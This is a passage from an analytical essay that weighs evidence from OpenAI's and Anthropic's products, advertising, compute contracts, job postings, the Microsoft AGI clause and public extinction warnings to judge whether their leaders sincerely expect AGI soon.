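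Newport also assumes that everyone at OpenAI agrees. Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* that several current and former OpenAI researchers had publicly expressed mixed feelings about Sora. One of them, John Hallman, wrote that he had "felt some concern" on learning of the launch, though he praised the team's work. Altman was then handing product decisions to Simo, whose job was to produce successful products whatever the researchers expected of AGI. But commercial momentum can't fully explain Sora, because Altman promoted it himself. In *Sora update #1* and other posts on his blog, he wrote that it felt to many at OpenAI like the "ChatGPT for creativity" moment.

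### How much the evidence is worth

Suppose a company would sell advertising with probability 0.6 if it believes AGI is near, because it needs the money but worries about distraction, and with probability 0.8 if it doubts that AGI is near. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, so learning that the company sells advertising should only slightly reduce someone's confidence that it believes AGI is near. Someone who was 50% confident should drop to 43%, and someone who was 80% confident should drop to 75%.

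Selling advertising would be strong evidence of doubt if companies that believed AGI was near hardly ever did it. If the probability that such a company would sell ads were 0.1 instead of 0.6, a 50% chance that OpenAI believed AGI was near would fall to 11%. An estimate of 0.1 would be reasonable for a company that expected AGI within a year, had enough cash to last until then, and had to take researchers or chips away from AGI to build an ad business. But OpenAI was short of capital, and advertising brought in money quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026) reported that sales had reached that rate within six weeks of launch.

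Sora fits Newport's argument better, because it used chips that OpenAI could have used for research. Sacra's *OpenAI reallocates GPUs to coding and enterprise* says that generating video took roughly 100 times as much computing as generating text. The Week's *OpenAI* cites estimates that a ten-second clip cost 2,000 times as much as a text answer. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* puts Sora's estimated running cost at $15 million a day. If that estimate is right, Sora cost about as much in a week as the ad pilot was on course to earn in its first year.

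If a company that believes AGI is near would launch such an app with probability 0.3, and a company that doubts it would do so with probability 0.6, the launch would lower the probability that OpenAI believes AGI is near from 50% to 33%. The advertising would lower it further, to 27%, or by less if the app and the advertising both followed from a single decision to build a large consumer business.

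### What became of the products

OpenAI's video app Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On 24 March OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) explained that the closure came "as we focus and compute demand grows" and said that the research team would keep simulating the physical world to advance robotics. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed before any money changed hands. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI set 26 April as the last day for the app and 24 September as the last day for developers' access to the model.

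OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, in the same week that it gave up Sora, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), and that it was concentrating on other products, according to TechSpot. The mode still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

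OpenAI's browser, Atlas, lasted a little longer. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) presented it as a step towards "a true super-assistant", but in July 2026 OpenAI told users that it would stop working on 9 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described this as a reorganisation more than a retreat, because OpenAI was moving Atlas's functions into a new ChatGPT desktop app while cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic.

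OpenAI kept its advertising business and expanded it. The Atlantic recalled that in 2024 Altman had said combining ads with AI would be a "last resort". OpenAI announced ads in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States in February, on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheaper Go subscription. On 31 August it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to keep ChatGPT free. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that autumn that the ads had reached 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers.

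OpenAI's advertising sales reached a rate of $3 billion a year on Cyber Monday, after reaching $2 billion less than a month earlier. Gupta, in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, quotes chief financial officer Sarah Friar's warning that the $3 billion rate was based on a single day. OpenAI's total revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), so advertising made up between 4% and 6% of it.

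Altman changed his mind about advertising after 2024. The change doesn't show whether he lost confidence in AGI or whether OpenAI's computing commitments grew faster than its subscriptions.

### Did anyone predict this?

Newport was right to doubt that Sora would last, and right that the reason would be the cost of making the videos. He was also right that advertising was coming. But he wrote that Altman was "betting his company" on ads and computer-generated pornography, and a year later ads brought in about a twentieth of OpenAI's revenue and ChatGPT still had no adult mode. A company that had given up on automating the economy might well have held on to mass entertainment, but OpenAI cut it back in favour of coding tools and business software, which are much closer to automating people's work. This counts only a little against Newport, because Anthropic had shown that such products could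 make a great deal of money.

OpenAI's defenders did not foresee the retreat either. Altman had warned in his blog that the company would make "some missteps", but that was consistent with almost any outcome. In the LessWrong thread, one participant thought Sora and Atlas were likely to be profitable and that OpenAI could no longer turn down a profitable product, but Sora, at least, turned out to be a drain on resources. Another made the thread's best guess, that OpenAI was trying to build an "everything app". By March 2026 the company was planning to merge ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex, though he had expected Sora to be part of the app too. Professional analysts also disagreed. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its AI video app*, one writer recalls predicting in December 2025 that the Disney deal would help make Sora the leading AI video app, while his colleague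 favoured Meta's rival app.

If launching Sora was evidence that OpenAI doubted AGI, closing it to free up chips should be at least weak evidence the other way. But the closure could be both sensible and a bad sign for the market. Robin Wigglesworth of the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week, took roughly that view when he wrote that it might suggest the AI bubble was starting to deflate.

OpenAI is still pursuing consumers. On 29 September 2026 Altman presented Dots, agents that work on people's tasks around the clock, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). He also said that the AI boom was more like a renaissance than an industrial revolution. He was talking about how AI should change people's lives and did not say that its effects would be small, so the comparison need not be a retreat from his claim in April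 that AI would dwarf steam engines.

### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and shows no ads in Claude. It made OpenAI's ads the theme of its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Friar said in early 2026 that about 60% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers. The nearest figure for Anthropic is a rough estimate from Sacra, an investment research service, that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. These differences alone don't show that Anthropic is serious about AGI and OpenAI is not.

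Anthropic has good commercial reasons to refuse ads whatever its leaders think about AGI. At the end of August, OpenAI was earning about $1 billion a year from ads with roughly a billion weekly users, or about $1 per user. If Claude had 100 million free users, a number chosen only for illustration, the same rate would bring Anthropic $100 million a year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* puts Anthropic's revenue for the June quarter alone at $11.6 billion, so a full year of ads would bring in less than 1% of what it earned in that quarter. Anthropic would also lose a selling point against ChatGPT if it ran ads.

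OpenAI seems to have pursued whichever customers would pay. If its beliefs about AGI had determined its choice of customers, it should have turned to businesses when its leaders became more confident about AGI. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) instead connected its turn to businesses in March with scarce computing power and a possible share sale, and MacRumors (2026) pointed to the success of Anthropic's tools for coding and office work. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept expanding its advertising.

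Beliefs about AGI may still have influenced Anthropic's early strategy. A company that expects AI to automate AI research has an extra reason to work on coding, because better coding tools speed up its own research as well as bringing in money. But a company that could not match ChatGPT's popularity might have chosen the same strategy without that expectation. Anthropic's refusal to sell ads would be stronger evidence of its beliefs if Claude had hundreds of millions of free users and the company needed the money.

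## What do spending, contracts and hiring show about expectations?

Frontier companies spend more on compute, the computing power used to train and run their models, than on anything else. They order much of it years before they know how many customers they will have, so their orders should reveal something about what they expect.

### Why a contract is better evidence than a plan

A company that signs a binding contract has to pay even if demand turns out to be weak. Suppose Northlight, the invented company, can order $10 billion of compute, which will earn it $16 billion if demand for AI is strong and $4 billion if demand is weak. Under a binding contract it will gain or lose $6 billion, so its leaders will sign only if they think strong demand is more likely than not. They could announce a plan to buy the same compute whatever they thought, because the company can drop a plan for free.

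Contracts often limit the buyer's losses. The table shows what Northlight's leaders would expect to gain under different terms.

| Terms | Leaders think strong demand is 80% likely | Leaders think strong demand is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Gain of $3.6 billion | Loss of $2.4 billion |
| Northlight can cancel for free once demand is clear | Gain of $4.8 billion | Gain of $1.8 billion |
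| Northlight pays in four stages and can stop after the first | Gain of $4.5 billion | Gain of $0.75 billion |
| The supplier bears two-thirds of any loss | Gain of $4.4 billion | Gain of $0.4 billion |

Pessimistic leaders would refuse the binding contract but accept any of the others, so only the binding contract shows that the leaders are optimists. Supplier financing has the effect in the last row only if the supplier takes on part of the loss. With an ordinary loan, that happens only if Northlight goes bankrupt before repaying it.

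### What Anthropic has signed

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The disclosure was in an amended S-1, a document for which the company can be liable. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) compares these commitments with Anthropic's $132 billion of cash and short-term investments, about a seventh as much. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that the largest deals differ in how firmly they bind the company.

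| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Five years per lease | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $121 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
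| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only on a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In a few cases, such as late delivery; Anthropic pays only for what arrives |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly: $34.9 billion can lapse if Lambda does not secure a site in time |

The Amazon contract works like the binding contract in the example. Mint's *Explained* describes a clause under which Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, so using less compute would not save it money. The SpaceX contract is much closer to the second row. It costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would pay roughly $22 billion for December to June, plus the fees for earlier months, and avoid most of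 the $120.5 billion.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion can be terminated or depends on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae. The remaining amount, roughly $682 billion, is firm. The total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion of AMD hardware, because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

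Some suppliers are also helping Anthropic to pay them. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of lease payments by issuing Broadcom convertible notes, which are debt that can be turned into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, and that Broadcom could then convert the notes at a 15% discount. Broadcom would share the risk of weak demand, but Anthropic would pay heavily if it had misjudged demand. Google could provide another $20 billion of financing and Amazon $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The three sums total $77 billion, less than 9% of the $895.4 billion in commitments, so most of the risk stays with Anthropic.

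Broadcom has gone further in a separate $63 billion deal. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic stops paying. This is some evidence that Broadcom expects Anthropic to pay. But the analyst Gil Luria thinks Broadcom has to offer such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which also supports some of its large customers. If he is right, Broadcom might have offered this one even if it doubted that Anthropic would pay.

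Anthropic has promised its suppliers much more money than its customers have promised it. The company warned investors that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could cut their spending, and nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from just two customers, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). If demand fell, Anthropic would lose revenue quickly and still owe Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Its leaders must therefore be fairly confident that demand will grow, but this doesn't show whether they expect AGI.

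### Could ordinary growth pay for it?

Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would cost about $90 billion a year. If Anthropic spends 60% of its revenue on compute, it would need about $150 billion a year in revenue to afford them. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, so it would need 2.2 times that annual rate.

The actual payments are less even. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The remaining payments continue until 2045.

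| Period | Due in the period | Average per year | Revenue needed per year, if compute takes 60% | Compared with third-quarter 2026 revenue at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion | $116 billion | 1.7 times |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion | $194 billion | 2.9 times |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion | 0.7 times |

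Anthropic's contracts will be hardest to afford from 2028 to 2030. If its revenue grew by about 47% a year, it would reach $194 billion by the spring of 2029, halfway through that period. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. Anthropic could therefore grow much more slowly and still afford what it has signed, but it would have to keep growing.

The 60% is only an assumption. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, which puts compute at 48% of revenue. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $242 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, or 3.6 times its current rate. It will probably also sign more contracts, which would raise that figure. But $242 billion is only 0.6% of the market that Anthropic described to investors. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts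 that market at $40 trillion, Anthropic's estimate of the value of all knowledge work in the world in 2025. The company could pay its bills by earning that 0.6%, which would require very popular software but not AGI.

Some early news coverage made Anthropic's commitments look much stranger than they are. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported from an earlier draft of the S-1 that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. The Korea Times gave the same figure as spending for the coming year. That would have been more than 100 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and a company planning it would have to expect something extraordinary.

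Anthropic also has an ordinary commercial reason to order early. It usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. A company that had just bought extra compute at those prices would want to order more in advance next time, whatever its leaders thought about AGI.

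In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute for training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serve paying customers. This is evidence that it expects its models to improve substantially, since a company that expected them to stay much the same would not divide its compute this way. It doesn't show how much improvement Anthropic expects, because a company that expected only steady progress would also have to keep training new models or lose its customers to OpenAI and Google.

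The likelihood ratio for AGI against strong growth is therefore probably not much above 1, as it was for Northlight's data centre. The commitments are much better evidence against the theory that Anthropic's leaders privately think AI is a bubble about to burst. The founders are risking their own wealth as well as other people's money. Anthropic could go bankrupt and leave its suppliers unpaid, but its shareholders, including the founders, would lose a great deal first. Anthropic raised another $107.3 billion when it listed, according to The Tech Portal. With the cash it already had, that would cover about two and a half years of these payments even without revenue, if it had no other costs.

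### OpenAI's projections

OpenAI filed its S-1 confidentially, so outsiders know its spending plans mainly from leaks and executives' remarks. Altman had said OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. In February 2026, Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a target of roughly $600 billion by 2030. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reported a target of $856 billion from a July presentation. The $1.4 trillion may cover a longer period, but the other two figures run to 2030, and OpenAI raised its target by more than 40% in five months.

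OpenAI can revise a target like this for free, so its $856 billion is not comparable with Anthropic's $895.4 billion. OpenAI's signed contracts include an October 2025 agreement to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. Even if all of that spending fell before 2031, it would cover 29% of the $856 billion. OpenAI has other contracts too, so the signed share is probably higher.

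The July presentation still shows what OpenAI wants investors to expect. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* says that OpenAI projected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, or growth of about 77% a year. OpenAI expected to take in $840 billion over the five years, slightly less than it would spend on compute alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, it would spend another $262 billion on everything else, leaving a shortfall of $278 billion for investors to cover. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March could run out in 2028. This plan is bolder than Anthropic's commitments require, but OpenAI could cut much of it if investors refused to fund it.

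### Revenue forecasts and AGI dates

Sceptics can use these forecasts against the companies. OpenAI's forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 would be less than 1% of Anthropic's $40 trillion market figure. That seems oddly small if OpenAI expected to have AGI, as its Charter defines it, by then. Anthropic's earlier forecasts were even smaller. In November 2025, Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* cited reports that the company was projecting $70 billion of revenue for 2028, less than 0.2% of the same market. Two months later, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years.

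A large change in the work AI can do may produce only a modest change in what its makers earn. Suppose that by 2030 AI did 10% of the world's $40 trillion of knowledge work, and that competition forced AI companies to charge a tenth of what people had charged for it. AI would have taken over work worth $4 trillion, but the industry would earn only $400 billion, and OpenAI's forecast of $350 billion would be optimistic. If AI instead did half of all knowledge work at the same discount, the industry would earn $2 trillion, and the forecast would look low for a market leader. So the forecast is hard to reconcile with AGI that spreads quickly, but it easily fits a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2029 and takes a decade to spread.

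Another answer is that companies leave AGI out of investor presentations because investors would not believe the resulting numbers, and would punish a company that missed them. This is plausible, but it implies that companies tell investors less than the companies themselves believe. A critic can reasonably ask why they would be less sincere in forecasts to people who are about to give them money than in their other forecasts.

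Anthropic's forecasts turned out far too low. Chivers (2025), in *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate*, reported a projection of $26 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year, and by the third quarter it was earning at almost the annual rate it had projected for 2028. Either its leaders gave investors a cautious figure that understated their beliefs, or the growth surprised them, which would mean they had expected less from AI in the short term than their public statements suggested.

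The forecasts are weak evidence that company leaders don't expect AGI soon. If leaders who expected AGI by 2028 had a 50% chance of giving investors such modest figures, and leaders who didn't had an 80% chance, then someone who was 50% confident that the leaders expected AGI by 2028 should become 38% confident after seeing the forecasts.

### Job postings

Companies' job postings also reveal their plans. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covers the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

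Technical roles that help customers use AI grew especially fast, from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's openings and from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. If so, the hiring is better evidence of how quickly AI will change the economy than of what the companies believe, because it suggests that businesses need a lot of help even with existing models.

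The study counted job advertisements, which are a poor guide to who works at a company. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. A single advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. The percentages also show only each type of job's share of the openings. If a company advertised 100 jobs one year and 400 the next, research could fall from 20% to 10% of openings while the number of research openings doubled.

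Even a real fall in research hiring would be ambiguous, because a company would need fewer researchers if it had given up on AGI or if it expected AI to do much of its research by 2028. Hiring sales staff is ambiguous too. They can bring in revenue within months, so a company might hire them to pay for its compute even if it expected AGI in three years. Dismissing them would also cost far less than leaving a ten-year contract with Amazon.

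Some of the smaller counts of job openings are better evidence of particular plans. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, 15 for a consumer device (apparently portable and with a camera), and seven for robotics. DeepMind had nine for robotics. Anthropic had no chip openings at the time but was hiring people to build simulated environments in which models learn to carry out long tasks. That work would help automate office jobs or AI research, and it would also improve the coding tools Anthropic already sold.

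### The clause that tried to define AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. For several years, their agreement included a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the clause defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter does.

That definition is too vague for a contract on which billions of dollars depend. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they don't necessarily reflect it. A company could in principle earn $100 billion from advertising with a mediocre chatbot, or lose money on a system that does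 brilliant scientific work. OpenAI currently projects that it will spend more cash than it brings in until 2030, so it might not meet a test based on profits it had actually earned this decade, however capable its models became.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement, and Microsoft announced its support for OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation (Microsoft, 2025). The agreement requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI can no longer trigger the clause by itself. Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI, which removed most of what it had stood to lose from such a declaration.

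On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that this also removed the panel and any formal duty on OpenAI to announce AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that the licence holds however far the technology advances. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit that Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* puts at $38 billion, citing a person with knowledge of the deal.

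OpenAI's leaders could have thought AGI was close and still given up a clause that rewarded them for reaching it, because they got a limit on the company's payments to Microsoft in return. Exame's *OpenAI renegocia acordo com Microsoft e deve economizar US$ 97 bilhões* (2026) reports that the payments could have reached $135 billion without the limit, and that the limit could save OpenAI $97 billion. Suppose that a panel's verification of AGI in 2028 would have cancelled the last $100 billion of those payments. OpenAI would have had to be 97% sure of getting that verification to prefer the clause to the limit. Leaders who were 80% sure would have taken the deal, even without the freedom it gave OpenAI to sell through Amazon and Google.

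OpenAI had given up the more valuable part of the clause in October 2025, when it let Microsoft keep using its models after AGI. A company that was certain of AGI before 2032 would have been very reluctant to do that. But OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for a restructuring that would help it raise capital, so the concession is only weak evidence of doubt.

Microsoft's motives are easier to establish. A person familiar with its position told the *Financial Times*, whose report The Irish Times carried, that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. Microsoft had reason to want that certainty however far away it thought AGI was, because an early or disputed declaration could have cut off its access to the models it had built its products on.

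## Are warnings of catastrophe a form of marketing?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. A ten-year compute contract puts a company's money at risk, but a public warning may cost nothing and might even bring money in. Critics accuse the companies of using warnings to advertise the power of their products, to invite rules that would burden their rivals, and to distract people from the harm AI already does.

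Leaders who believe their warnings could gain in all these ways too. Evidence that they are insincere would therefore have to be something we would expect from marketing but not from sincere fear.

### Advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, defines it as criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype around a technology. For example, a campaigner who warns that AI will read everyone's emotions and manipulate whole populations accepts the seller's claim that it can read emotions. A Vice podcast with Vinsel as its guest, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, applied the idea to talk of AI doom.

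Vinsel was criticising critics, but a seller can give the same kind of warning. Criti-hype explains how such a warning could help sales. It doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated, because that depends on what the technology can do.

If warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect the companies with the most AI to sell to warn the most, and to have started when they had something to sell. We would expect neither if the fear were sincere. Up to the end of 2024, most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs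 its rival xAI, was the only serving head of a technology giant to say explicitly that AI could end humanity. Google's Sundar Pichai came close when he said that humanity might lose control of it.

This is weaker evidence against the advertising charge than it looks. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, so they would gain less from a model seeming dangerous than the company that trained it would. Meta is a better comparison because it trains its own large models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. If he had thought such fears helped sell AI, he would have had a reason to encourage them.

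Leaders who did warn also softened their message as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023 that he did not think humanity would go extinct, and his September 2024 blog post about AI's future did not mention extinction. A month later, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go. But by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, the warnings had grown louder again. That is consistent with the charge that the warnings are advertising, but also with sincere fear, because the models had become far more capable.

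The founders' statements and actions from before they had anything to sell are better evidence. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei worked on AI's risks in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar point about Musk, who gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of stoking fear for commercial reasons.

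Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made some of the founders' private emails public. In one from May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This shows that he talked about AI in private much as he did in public. But Musk was rich and already afraid of AI, and Altman wanted his support, so Altman had a reason to please him even in a private email.

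An email from September 2017 is harder to explain as marketing. In it, two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the structure he wanted for OpenAI could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk was then their most important backer, and they are unlikely to have risked losing his money over a technology they thought was imaginary.

Some employees have also given up or risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him his equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero mentions the possibility that Coxon's departure was part of an orchestrated campaign, but sets it aside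 as irrelevant to his argument.

These resignations are good evidence of what Kokotajlo and Coxon believed, and they count against the theory that everyone inside the companies knows the danger is made up. They are weaker evidence of what Altman and Amodei believe. Thousands of colleagues stayed and kept their shares, and some of them may think the danger is small.

### Anthropic's essay and its share sale

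Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June 2026 and published its essay on self-improving AI three days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers wondered whether the company was stirring up hype before its share sale.

A company that warns often will sometimes do so near a share sale by chance. Anthropic or Amodei published or endorsed at least six prominent warnings in the first eleven months of 2026. Amodei published essays in January, June, September and November, Anthropic published its own on 4 June, and both supported a letter from AI employees in July. If these six had fallen on random days, the chance that at least one would come within a week of the filing was about 24%. If Anthropic was timing its warnings to the share sale, that chance was close to 100%. A warning that close to the filing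 is therefore about four times as likely if the timing was deliberate, so someone who thought deliberate timing as likely as not should now be about 80% confident of it. Amodei's June essay adds little further evidence if both June essays belonged to a single campaign.

Deliberate timing would not show that the warning was insincere. A company frightened of self-improving AI would also want to publish when journalists were paying attention, and a share sale attracts them.

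The rest of the year fits the theory only partly. Amodei's January essay, which Axios summarised as a warning of civilisation-level damage, came four months before the filing. Quartz thought even this essay read partly as a "positioning statement", so a critic could say the campaign had started early. But a theory that allows a warning at any time in the year before a share sale predicts very little. It predicts more clearly that Anthropic's warnings should become rarer now that it has sold the shares, although a listed company still cares about its share price.

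Some investors think warnings are bad for business. Gavin Baker complained on the *All-In* podcast in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI, and feared that this was making business harder for AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, notes that the public's dislike of AI has also contributed to opposition to new data centres. Amodei replied that the public's distrust had deeper causes, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Baker's complaint shows that warning the public hurts AI companies' business, but it doesn't refute the charge that the warnings are advertising, because they could impress corporate customers and still alarm people who live near a proposed data centre.

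### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of seeking this by using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge, saying that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

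If this charge is right, a company should ask for rules that burden its rivals more than itself and resist rules that do the opposite. Anthropic's proposals only partly fit that pattern. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that would apply only to developers above certain thresholds. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Kahn quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries hard to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Lawfare reports that he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies.

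Suppose following the rules costs $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million. Exempting companies of that size would spare the smaller one this cost. But a challenger would lose its exemption just as it became a serious rival, and would then pay the same $50 million out of much smaller revenue than Anthropic's. So an exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture but doesn't refute it.

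Regulation may be worth having even if it favours large companies somewhat. Kahn points out that San Francisco's food safety rules probably suit big chains better than family restaurants, but that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules.

In 2024 OpenAI and Google, along with Meta, opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States at binding safety rules for AI. The capture charge does not predict this, because companies that wanted regulation to hold back smaller rivals had a reason to support the bill. Their opposition looks more like an ordinary dislike of being regulated. It also makes their general calls for regulation less credible, because a company can easily support rules in the abstract if it expects to fight each actual bill.

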